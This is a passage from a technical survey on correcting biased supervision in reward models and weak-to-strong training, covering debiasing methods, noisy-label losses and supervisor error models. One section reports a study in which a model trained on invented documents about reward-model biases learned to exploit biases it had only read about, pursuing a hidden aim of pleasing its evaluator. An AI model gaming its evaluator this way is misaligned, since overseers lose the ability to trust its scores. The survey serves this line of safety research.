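Average scores on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed, and agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Training on the new pairs teaches the model that a feature is bad, not that it is irrelevant, and the original reward models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did. If the longer answer won 800 of 1,000 comparisons, adding 600 pairs in which it loses would balance the data, and adding more would create a bias against length. Each new pair takes its winner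 from the original annotators' choices, so it repeats any mistakes they made.

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) pair each prompt with answers to other prompts and label the results by rule: an answer written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. A feature such as length or bold type then appears about equally often in winners and losers, with no need to edit text or name the feature. The team expanded 700,000 human and AI preference pairs into a training set of 2.4 million, keeping only the new examples that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about.

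The new reward model raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 51.5 to 65.6 percent, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6 to 90.6 percent. A chatbot trained with the new model won 52.5 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 after a correction for length, up from 33.5 percent. Without the correction, its win rate rose only from 41.1 to 43.3 percent. Its average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this kind of augmentation effective.

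The rule-based labels avoid the raters' biases, but they mostly teach relevance. The original comparisons between two relevant answers stay in the data with their labels unchanged, so a reward model could fit all the data by checking relevance first and then favouring the longer of two relevant answers. The shorter answers suggest this did not happen much.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds edits that change an answer's quality. In its method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of them. The better version is labeled as preferred. An edit may also change other features, such as making an answer longer as well as clearer, so Crome also pairs the same two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Average accuracy on RewardBench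 rose by up to 5.4 percent, with gains of up to 13.2 percent on safety and 7.2 percent on reasoning. The developer does not have to name the bias, but has to trust the language model's choice of qualities and its edits.

In the 2026 BiasReducer experiments, retraining on edited pairs helped less than editing the reward model's final layer.

### Compared with a bias-only model

Both approaches usually require someone to name the heuristic. RRM avoids this by assuming that an answer's quality depends only on its relation to the prompt. A developer who trains an expert on answers without their questions makes the same assumption. But a wrong calculation is wrong whatever the question was, so this assumption may have contributed to RRM's lower accuracy on reasoning.

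A bias-only model needs no edited text, but one that predicts the rater's choices from length alone can also remove the advantage that longer answers deserve. Edits that change only the cue can be more selective. If training requires that padding not change an answer's score, an answer that is longer because it contains more useful information can still score higher. The developer also does not need to know how strong the bias is to use these edits. Adding empty words to an answer is fairly easy, but it is much harder to make an argument less persuasive without also making it less correct.

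Cue edits could also help with label-flipping errors, which a length expert misses when the classes are balanced. The supervisor that gets 80 percent of long questions wrong is always right on short ones, so if the developer can shorten a long question without changing its answer, the supervisor may label the short version correctly. This works only if length itself causes the mistakes. If long questions are harder for another reason, the supervisor will probably get the shortened version wrong too.

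## Supervisor errors that the bias-only model misses

A student trained with a bias-only model learns the label's log-odds minus the bias-only model's log-odds. If the supervisor makes a second kind of systematic error that the bias-only model does not cover, the student learns that error along with the truth.

The rater from the earlier examples favours the better answer by 4 to 1 and the longer one by 9 to 1. Suppose the rater also favours the more confident-sounding answer by 6 to 1. The developer has an exact length expert, but nobody has noticed the effect of tone. The table shows the probability of picking the better answer.

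| Better answer | Rater | Student, length expert | Student, length and tone experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more confident | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Longer, less confident | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Shorter, more confident | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Shorter, less confident | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A student that matches the rater gets three of the four kinds of pair right, but one trained with the length expert gets only two right. In the second row, the better answer is longer and the worse one sounds more confident. The rater chose the better answer because the preference for length outweighed the preference for a confident tone, so a student without the length preference chooses the worse one. If the four kinds are equally common, correcting only the length bias lowers the student's accuracy from 75 to 50 percent, while correcting both biases raises it to 100 percent.

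An expert trained on the rater's choices can also attribute part of the confidence bias to length. Suppose the longer answer is the more confident one in 90 percent of pairs, and quality is unrelated to either. The rater then picks the longer answer 92 percent of the time, so the expert learns odds of 12 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The student ends up with a slight bias against length, 1.3 to 1. It also keeps the full 6-to-1 preference for confidence, because the expert gives a long, hesitant answer the same odds as a long, confident one.

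### Removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a general rule for this in a simplified linear model, where the true signal and several shortcuts each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of the label. The developer "covers" a shortcut by editing the training examples until it no longer predicts the label. Like an exact expert, this removes the shortcut's contribution. The student classifies an input correctly when the margin

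$$M = s_{\text{truth}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

is positive. Each $s$ is the strength of one influence, and the sums run over the shortcuts that remain uncovered.

When the bias-only model covers one more shortcut, the student's margin rises on inputs where that shortcut was misleading and falls where it was helpful. The margin therefore always improves in the worst case, where every uncovered shortcut misleads, but accuracy on a particular group of inputs can fall. The student gets every group right only if the true signal outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. In the rater example, quality at 4 to 1 does not outweigh tone at 6 to 1. If the preference for a confident tone were only 3 to 1, the length expert alone would be enough.

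Alavi tested the rule on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on images where only the background was misleading. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on images where only the watermark was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose, from 66.5 percent to 85.8 with the watermark covered, 93.4 with the background covered and 98.2 with both covered.

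In another test with eight shortcuts, using a bias-only model that covered four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. Both tests used correct labels, so they concern dataset bias rather than supervisor error, but the same sum applies to a rater whose biases add on the log-odds scale.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) had already documented the effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They built a dataset of photographs for telling urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95 percent of the time, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model loses when one or both cues don't match the car. The correction here is group DRO, which trains on whichever group of images the model currently handles worst and so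 needs labels for the shortcuts.

| Shortcut labels used | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Three other methods that use shortcut labels showed the same pattern. Each increased reliance on whichever shortcut had no labels, but reduced the loss when both cues were misleading.

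Methods that infer the shortcut from a weak learner had the same problem. One of them, JTT, trains a model briefly and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong. When the brief training lasted one epoch, the accuracy drop from a misleading background fell to 8.1 points, but the drop from a misleading object rose to 13.3. With two epochs, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points, respectively. Li, Evtimov and colleagues traced this to the order in which models learn the shortcuts. After one epoch, an ordinary model's predictions matched the background on 82.6 percent of images and the object on 60.6 percent, but after two epochs both figures were about 71 percent. A weak learner therefore mostly captures the shortcut that dominates when its training stops. This also applies to the small or briefly trained experts used when nobody has named the bias.

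### Combining several experts

The 2020 comparison of NLI methods by Liu and colleagues shows that experts can interfere with each other, which complicates the obvious remedy of using one expert per known bias. A product with three experts scored below ordinary training on HANS. Using the sentence-length expert alone also hurt performance, even though it was a weak predictor, only 6.1 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

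One likely reason is that the experts count the same evidence twice. If two experts both learn odds of 9 to 1 from the same evidence, their product gives odds of 81 to 1, and the student learns a bias of 9 to 1 in the opposite direction to compensate. Multiplying the weights from three reweighting methods did even worse than the product of experts, scoring 54.6 percent on HANS.

Training three models separately, each corrected for one bias, and then combining their predictions worked better. This ensemble scored 72.5 percent on HANS, compared with 63.8 for ordinary training, and 84.5 on MNLI, compared with 83.5. It matched or beat ordinary training on six of the seven adversarial tests. But the baseline was a single model, and combining several models usually helps even when none of them is corrected for a bias.

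An ensemble would also remove only part of a rater's errors. A student corrected for length keeps the preference for a confident tone, and one corrected for tone keeps the preference for length. Averaging their log-odds halves each bias on that scale, reducing the odds from 9:1 to 3:1 for length and from 6:1 to about 2.4:1 for tone. When both biases favour the worse answer, together they still outweigh quality.

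The developer can avoid this by fitting both experts together, so that each accounts only for its share of the rater's choices, and training a single student with them. But the developer has to know about both biases.

### How much of the supervisor's error a student copies

An error that the bias-only model misses does harm only if the student learns it. Burns and colleagues measured this by how often a student agrees with its supervisor. If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, a perfect student agrees with it on 60 percent of inputs. If they agree on 70 percent, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10 percent of all inputs, which is at least a quarter of the supervisor's mistakes.

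With plain fine-tuning, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This was true of text classification, chess puzzles and chat preferences, and of models of every size, so all the students copied some of the supervisor's errors.

Students can learn these errors quickly. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so memorising individual labels cannot explain the decline. It was learning a pattern in the errors that carried over to new inputs. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

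Yet on inputs that the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones did, even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns and there was no early stopping to limit the copying. The two findings are compatible because a large student can lose accuracy by copying errors and still copy fewer than a small student does.

The auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own predictions, made the student agree less with its supervisor, mainly where the supervisor was wrong. In a few settings, the student's predictions matched the correct answers more often than they matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on.

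### Equal accuracy, different errors

To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors that were all exactly as accurate as a real weak model. They started from the true labels and flipped one of the following:

- random labels
- the labels of the longest prompts
- the labels of the shortest prompts
- the labels about which a strong model trained on the truth was least confident
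- the labels that this strong model got right with the most confidence

The results varied widely even though every supervisor had the same error rate. Students often improved throughout training when the errors were random. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often improved at first and later copied the errors. They began copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts.

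The supervisor's errors on the longest prompts are flipped labels. A length expert misses such errors when the classes are roughly balanced, as they were here, so product-of-experts training cannot remove them, even though their cause is as simple as prompt length. Students learned these errors quickly.

In a third condition of the linear classifier experiment described at the start, Burns and colleagues took labels from a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce, then flipped some of those labels at random. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

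### Why some errors pass through

For linear students, Li and Cai give an exact account of what gets through. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, with average squared size $e_{\text{in}}^2$, and a part that it cannot, with size $e_{\text{out}}^2$. A student that learns the closest function it can represent then has

$$\text{supervisor's error} = e_{\text{in}}^2 + e_{\text{out}}^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = a + e_{\text{in}}^2,$$

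where $a$ is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. The student beats its supervisor when $e_{\text{out}}^2$ is larger than $a$.

So a bias expert is worth building only for an error that the student would otherwise inherit. Li and Cai also prove that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by the student's error in excess of $a$.

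Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer errors, although the formula might seem to imply the opposite because larger students can represent more functions. This is plausibly because training time matters as well as capacity. Li and Cai's broader results cover students whose training stops early. These students learn some patterns fully and others hardly at all. A large pretrained model may learn the task in relatively few steps and need many more to learn a small model's peculiar mistakes.

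Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse this order of learning in a small image network trained by an even simpler one. Some of their artificial images contain only an easy signal, some only a hard signal, and some both. The supervisor can learn only the easy signal, so it is right on nearly every image that contains one and guesses on the rest. In their experiment, 30 percent of the images had only hard signals, and the supervisor was right 85.1 percent of the time.

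The student can learn the hard signal from images that contain both, because their labels are almost all correct. What happened next depended on the number of images:

- With 75 images, the student fitted every label, and its test accuracy stayed close to the supervisor's.
- With 2,000 images, it eventually beat the supervisor despite fitting the labels, including the wrong ones.
- With 20,000 images, it was nearly perfect early in training, then got worse.

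Oh and colleagues prove that, when data is abundant, the student at some early point predicts the *true* label of every training image, including the mislabelled ones. They observed the later decline but did not prove it. They attribute it to the mislabelled images, whose gradients stay large and come to dominate training because those of correctly labelled images soon become very small. As described earlier, a confident bias expert can have the same effect from the start of training.

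The early correction depends on the kind of error. This supervisor's mistakes on hard images are random and unrelated to the signals in those images. A rater who favours a confident tone makes mistakes that depend on a visible feature, as with the longest prompts, so the student may learn the error as early as it learns the task.

### Resistance to errors or ignorance of the supervisor

One possible explanation for why larger students copy fewer errors is that strong models have learned the task well in pretraining, and a small model's errors do not fit what they learned. If so, the errors that a bias expert misses should matter less as students improve.

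The other possible explanation, which Burns and colleagues raise, is that today's students lack a good model of their supervisor. Nobody pretrained the students in their experiments to predict the outputs of the small language models that supervised them. But future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. If a student can already predict how a rater would judge an answer, copying that judgment may be easier than judging the answer itself, and more capable students would then copy their supervisors more.

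Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by adding to every prompt a sentence that stated the supervisor's label and asked for the student's opinion. The student could imitate its supervisor perfectly by copying the label.

| Training | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

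The improvement over the supervisor almost disappeared. The students were equally capable and the labels equally accurate, so the difficulty of imitating the supervisor had protected them. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the results varied widely, with an average of 0.046 and a spread of 0.108.

This supports the second reading, as does how quickly students learned to flip the labels of long prompts, an error that is unnatural but easy to learn. The test exaggerates the danger, since no model can predict a person as reliably as it can read a label in its prompt. It shows what happens when the prediction is perfect, but doesn't measure how close current models are to that.

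A bias-only model that read only the added sentence would not help, for the same reason that the supervisor cannot serve as its own expert. A developer could delete the sentence, but that would not remove what a model has learned about people from pretraining.

A student that knows its evaluator's weaknesses might exploit even those that never affected its training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it went on to exploit others that it had only read about. The experiment shows that a model can learn the general aim of pleasing its evaluator instead of a list of separate biases. It does not show that ordinary training on human ratings would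 have this effect, because the researchers supplied the knowledge and rewarded its use. If a student did learn this aim, an expert for length would remove the evidence for one bias, but the rater's other errors would still be evidence for the aim.

### Errors that the supervisor and student share

Even if strong students resist unnatural errors, that doesn't protect them from mistakes they would have made anyway. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models make the same mistakes than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. They then repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 text-classification tasks, using a version of the confidence loss.

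Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes already resembled the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Most of the raw correlation may therefore reflect how much better the supervisor was at the task, though similarity still mattered.

On average, accuracy was 75.1 percent for the student before training, 79.2 percent for the supervisor and 82.5 percent for the trained student. The same strong models reached 86.3 percent when trained on true labels, so the PGR was about 0.46. Where the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on true labels was right, the trained student was right 71.9 percent of the time. The tasks have two possible answers, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake in the other 28.1 percent of these cases.

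The student was also right on 42.2 percent of the inputs where the supervisor was right and the model trained on true labels was wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, because two training runs of the same model rarely produce exactly the same mistakes. If Goel and colleagues are even partly right, a correction that pushes the student away from everything its supervisor predicts would also remove useful knowledge.

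Models may increasingly share mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 open models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued.

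According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), earlier research found that combining several reward models makes it harder for a chatbot to earn high scores with bad answers, but does not prevent it, because the models often share systematic errors.

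## Noisy-label and debiasing methods on weak-to-strong benchmarks

On weak-to-strong benchmarks, the label errors come from a small model, and nobody has a description of them from which to build a bias-only model. Researchers have therefore tried more general remedies, such as changing the loss, letting the student keep some of its own answers, discarding doubtful labels and modelling the supervisor's errors. Most of these gave small or inconsistent gains. The larger gains came mainly from methods that rely on what the student has already learned, or on correct labels from another dataset.

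### Losses that discount doubtful labels

Under ordinary cross-entropy, a label that the student finds implausible produces a large gradient. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss for noisy labels, reduces the influence of such labels because they are more likely to be wrong. If the student gives an example's label a probability of $p_y$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, the gradient shrinks by a factor of $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 0.7$, a label that the student considers 90 percent likely keeps 93 percent of its usual influence, while one that it considers 5 percent likely keeps only 12 percent.

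A product of experts does nearly the opposite, giving more influence to labels to which the bias-only model assigns low probability. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* notes that generalised cross-entropy made a model more biased in earlier work with correct labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", the OpenAI paper that introduced the weak-to-strong setup, reports that generalised cross-entropy did not improve on the ordinary loss. Adding random noise to the weak labels made them harder for students to imitate, especially early in training, but did not improve the final result either. These experiments were preliminary and not carefully tuned. Even with tuning, a robust loss can only help while the student gives the wrong labels low probability. Once the student has learned the pattern in its supervisor's mistakes, it gives the wrong labels as much probability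 as the right ones.

Other researchers have reversed the loss. Let $w_k$ and $p_k$ be the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to label $k$. Ordinary training on soft labels is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the supervisor's. The reverse KL divergence swaps the two:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_k w_k \log \frac{w_k}{p_k}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{w_k}.$$

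Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that reverse KL makes the student concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions instead of matching its whole distribution. They tested it with four sizes of GPT-2 on two preference datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of models and data. Reverse cross-entropy ($-\sum_k p_k \log w_k$) matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12.

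With only two labels, as in these experiments, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student's probabilities equal the supervisor's. A student that fits the labels perfectly therefore copies its supervisor under either loss, so the gain must come from an imperfect fit. Yao and colleagues also warn that reverse KL could amplify extreme noise.

Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student puts all its probability on whichever answer the supervisor rates more likely, however small the margin. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) shrank the supervisor's probabilities almost to 50–50 without changing which answer it rated more likely. Accuracy stayed high with reverse cross-entropy and dropped rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy. This shows that reverse cross-entropy tolerates low confidence in the supervisor, but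 it still trains the student towards the supervisor's answer when that answer is wrong.

The paper's own loss, confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, uses reverse cross-entropy when the supervisor's confidence is below a threshold and ordinary cross-entropy otherwise. The symmetric loss is a weighted sum of the two, and the auxiliary confidence loss is described below. The table gives accuracy on each dataset, averaged over six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models.

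| Loss | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 95.2 | 67.4 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.9 | 68.0 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 95.2 | 68.0 |
| Confidence-adaptive | 95.5 | 68.4 |
| Symmetric | 95.3 | 68.7 |

The confidence-adaptive loss beat ordinary cross-entropy for every pair, but the median gain was only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the largest was 3.2 points. Reverse cross-entropy alone did worse than ordinary cross-entropy for five of the six pairs on harmlessness, a less favourable result than Yao and colleagues reported. Neither reversed loss addresses a supervisor that is confidently wrong, as a rater who strongly prefers longer answers would often be.

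### Letting the student keep its own answer

The OpenAI team's most successful method, the auxiliary confidence loss, trains the student partly on its own predictions. For a yes-or-no question, let $w$ be the supervisor's probability of "yes" and $p$ the student's. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, \hat{p}),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between the student's prediction and a target. The second target, $\hat{p}$, is the student's own answer turned into a hard label: 1 if $p$ is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero during the first fifth of training to a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

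Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, this is the same as training on the single mixed target $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat{p}$. Bootstrapping, an older method for handling noisy labels, also mixes the given label with the network's own prediction.

The next table compares the losses when the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.73. The middle columns show the size of the push towards "yes" for a student that leans towards "yes" and for one that is confident in "no". For the confidence loss, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and the cutoff is 0.5.

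| Loss | Student at 0.60 | Student at 0.05 | Student's probability when the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Reverse KL | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 0.24 | 0.05 | Approaches 1 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.93 from 0.60, 0.18 from 0.05 |

With enough training on this question, the other three losses make the student give the supervisor's answer. Only the confidence loss allows a student that starts with "no" to keep that answer.

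With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on 22 text-classification tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It also made the choice of when to stop training less important. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping according to true labels instead of weak ones added about 15 percentage points to the PGR with the ordinary loss, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

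The confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. This is expected, because the method strengthens the student's existing answers, and a small student's answers are more often wrong. If a large student shared a rater's preference for length, the method would strengthen that preference too.

On chat preferences, the OpenAI team had more success by first fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations, including rejected answers, without labels showing which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training.

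EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested the confidence loss on open models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Ordinary weak-to-strong training worked on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, and chance alone would produce 16 or more wins only about 1.3 percent of the time. However, two statistical tests that account for the size of the differences gave only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.135 and 0.079), so the wins were probably real but small, with some larger losses. EleutherAI notes that the original results also show little effect at about this scale.

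Three related ideas did not help consistently:

- using the student's own probabilities as the second target, without turning them into hard labels
- training only on examples where the student was still unsure
- relabelling the data with the trained student and then training a fresh copy on the new labels

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, recombining the student's predictions with the same weak labels can add little, and further improvement requires a larger student or new information.

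### Training on fewer labels

A developer can also try to discard the wrong labels, most simply by keeping only those in which the supervisor is most confident. The OpenAI team kept the top 5 to 20 percent for each class. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60 percent accurate, but not once their accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent, even though the supervisors' confidence was a good guide to how often they were right. Confident labels are more accurate, but they are fewer and probably come from easier examples.

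EleutherAI used the student's internal activations instead of the supervisor's confidence, training simple classifiers, or probes, to predict the weak labels from them. One type of probe used the labels of the 50 most similar examples, and another was a logistic regression. They then either removed the 10 percent of examples where the probe's prediction differed most from the weak label, or replaced all the weak labels with the probe's predictions. Both methods did worse overall than training on all the original weak labels, although they helped on some datasets.

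Such a probe can find isolated mistakes, because they stand out from the labels of similar examples. But if a supervisor usually picks the longer answer, a probe trained on its labels will learn the same pattern and may flag as mistakes the cases where the supervisor correctly chose the shorter answer.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) assesses individual steps of reasoning about biology by checking both whether several automatic judges agree about a step and whether they tend to agree about similar steps. Agreement does not reveal a mistake that all the judges make, but these judges have some outside information because they are given the correct final answer.

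The trust network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, described earlier, uses correct labels from one dataset to learn which of the weak model's answers on another dataset are right. It generally selected better training data than rules that did not use such labels. The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice datasets for the 13-billion-parameter student, whose supervisor was right 43.1 percent of the time.

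| Training data | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 73.8 |
| Random weak labels | 74.7 |
| Labels in which the supervisor is most confident | 75.1 |
| Labels on which two weak models agree | 76.7 |
| Labels that a public reward model scores highest | 78.4 |
| Labels that the trust network scores highest | 80.9 |
| Correct labels | 81.2 |

The last weakly supervised student reaches a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.99, but the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.81 because it starts far above its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student. By that measure, training on random weak labels achieves 12 percent of the gain from training on correct labels, and training on filtered weak labels achieves 96 percent.

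In mathematics, the filter mattered less. Before reinforcement learning, a student with 8 billion parameters solved 18.9 percent of problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition. Its supervisor solved 4.3 percent. After reinforcement learning, the student solved 26.0 percent when trained on randomly chosen weak answers, 26.6 percent with filtered weak answers and 27.4 percent with correct answers.

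On chess puzzles, training on filtered weak labels sometimes works better than training on correct ones. The largest Qwen student found the best move in 44.1 percent of puzzles after training on filtered labels and in 39.9 percent after training on correct labels for other puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6 percent. Most of the advantage therefore came from the filter's choice of puzzles. In another model family, the largest student scored 41.5 percent with filtered labels and 54.5 percent with correct ones, so the filter does not always make up for a weak supervisor.

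The filter also made it possible to train models in a chain, with each student supervising the next larger one. This raised the largest Qwen student's score to 48.2 percent. The OpenAI team had found that a chain of intermediate models helped on chess but gave only small gains on text classification and none on chat preferences.

### When the supervisor learned from biased data

None of these experiments controls what the supervisor's mistakes depend on. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* controls this by training the supervisor on data with a known shortcut. One of its datasets is Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Birds on the opposite background form the minority group, which makes up 5 percent of the original training images. The researchers varied the minority's share in both the labelled images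 that train the supervisor and the unlabelled images that the supervisor labels for the student.

Their theory covers a linear version of the problem. In the simplest case, the supervisor and the student represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of weakly labelled examples. The average squared errors are then

$$\text{supervisor} = c\,\big[k + D\,(r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{sup}})^2\big], \qquad \text{student} = c\,\big[1 + D\,(r_{\text{stu}} - r_{\text{sup}})^2\big].$$

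Here $r_{\text{sup}}$, $r_{\text{stu}}$ and $r_{\text{test}}$ are the minority group's shares of the supervisor's, student's and test data. $D$ measures how different the two groups are, and $k$, which is at least 2, grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups. $c$ is the variance of the noise in the original labels, multiplied by the number of task features per labelled example.

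If the two training sets have the same share of minority examples, the student's second term disappears and the student always beats its supervisor. If the shares differ, the student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose $k = 2$, $D = 20$, and the minority makes up 40 percent of the supervisor's data, 10 percent of the student's and 50 percent of the test data. The supervisor's error is then $2.2c$ and the student's is $2.8c$. If the minority also made up 40 percent of the student's data, the student's error would be $c$.

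If the supervisor is biased, giving the student more balanced data can reduce the student's advantage over it. The formula for the supervisor suggests that this happens because the supervisor's labels are most accurate on data with the same mix of groups as its own training data.

The researchers tested this on four image datasets, using pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models and training only the final layer of each. When the supervisor and student both learned from images with the original imbalance, the student outperformed the supervisor on all four datasets. The student's advantage shrank as its own images became more balanced.

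The study's remedy does not require anyone to label the groups:

1. Train the student on the supervisor's labels in the ordinary way.
2. Keep the images on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for those images, using generalised cross-entropy.

The researchers tested it with a biased supervisor and balanced student data, and with a balanced supervisor and biased student data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3 percent on a dataset of faces to 11.7 percent on ImageNet-9, which contains photographs of common objects. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group rose by a relative 21 percent. Replacing the robust loss, generalised cross-entropy, with the ordinary loss reduced average accuracy by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Keeping all the images reduced it by more,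 between 2.7 and 5.1 points.

When the supervisor was biased, the confident subset disproportionately left out minority images. A bias-only model would emphasise these images. But a biased supervisor is more often wrong about them, so discarding them can be better than learning from them.

However, the bias in the theory differs from a rater's preference for longer answers. The supervisor in the theory learns from labels that are correct apart from random noise, and both errors shrink towards zero as it gets more labels ($c$ falls). The rater's preference would remain no matter how many pairs the rater judged.

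### A model of the supervisor's errors

The highest scores on a weak-to-strong benchmark come from a project in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The researchers tuned four earlier methods by hand, including training on all weak labels and training only on confident ones, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days, reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

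Wen and colleagues do not say which method scored 0.97, but they describe five others:

| Method | How it uses the weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS + Evolution Strategy | Mostly to weight examples and to set the direction of a pattern found inside the student | 0.93 |
| EM Posterior | Combines them with the student's answers through a model of the supervisor's errors | 0.78 |
| Overlap Density | Keeps the half that best fits the student's representation of similar examples | 0.75 |
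| MDL Curriculum | Trains on the confident half first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Replaces them with the student's predictions, softened where the student learns little | 0.62 |

EM Posterior is the closest to a noise channel. Its error model consists of two logistic regressions, which estimate how likely the supervisor is to choose answer A when A is better and when B is better. Their inputs are the supervisor's confidence, the untrained student's average log-odds, how much those log-odds vary between prompts, and whether the student and supervisor agree. The fit maximises the probability of the supervisor's labels. The method then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's answer, as a prior, with the supervisor's label. It trains the student on the resulting probabilities and refits the error model with the student's new predictions, and it does both steps twice.

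Suppose the student initially gives A a 30 percent chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses A. If the error model estimates that the supervisor chooses A 90 percent of the time when A is better and 20 percent when it is worse, the new probability is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 0.66,$$

so the student trains towards A. If the two rates are 60 and 50 percent, the probability is only 0.34, and the student trains towards B despite the label.

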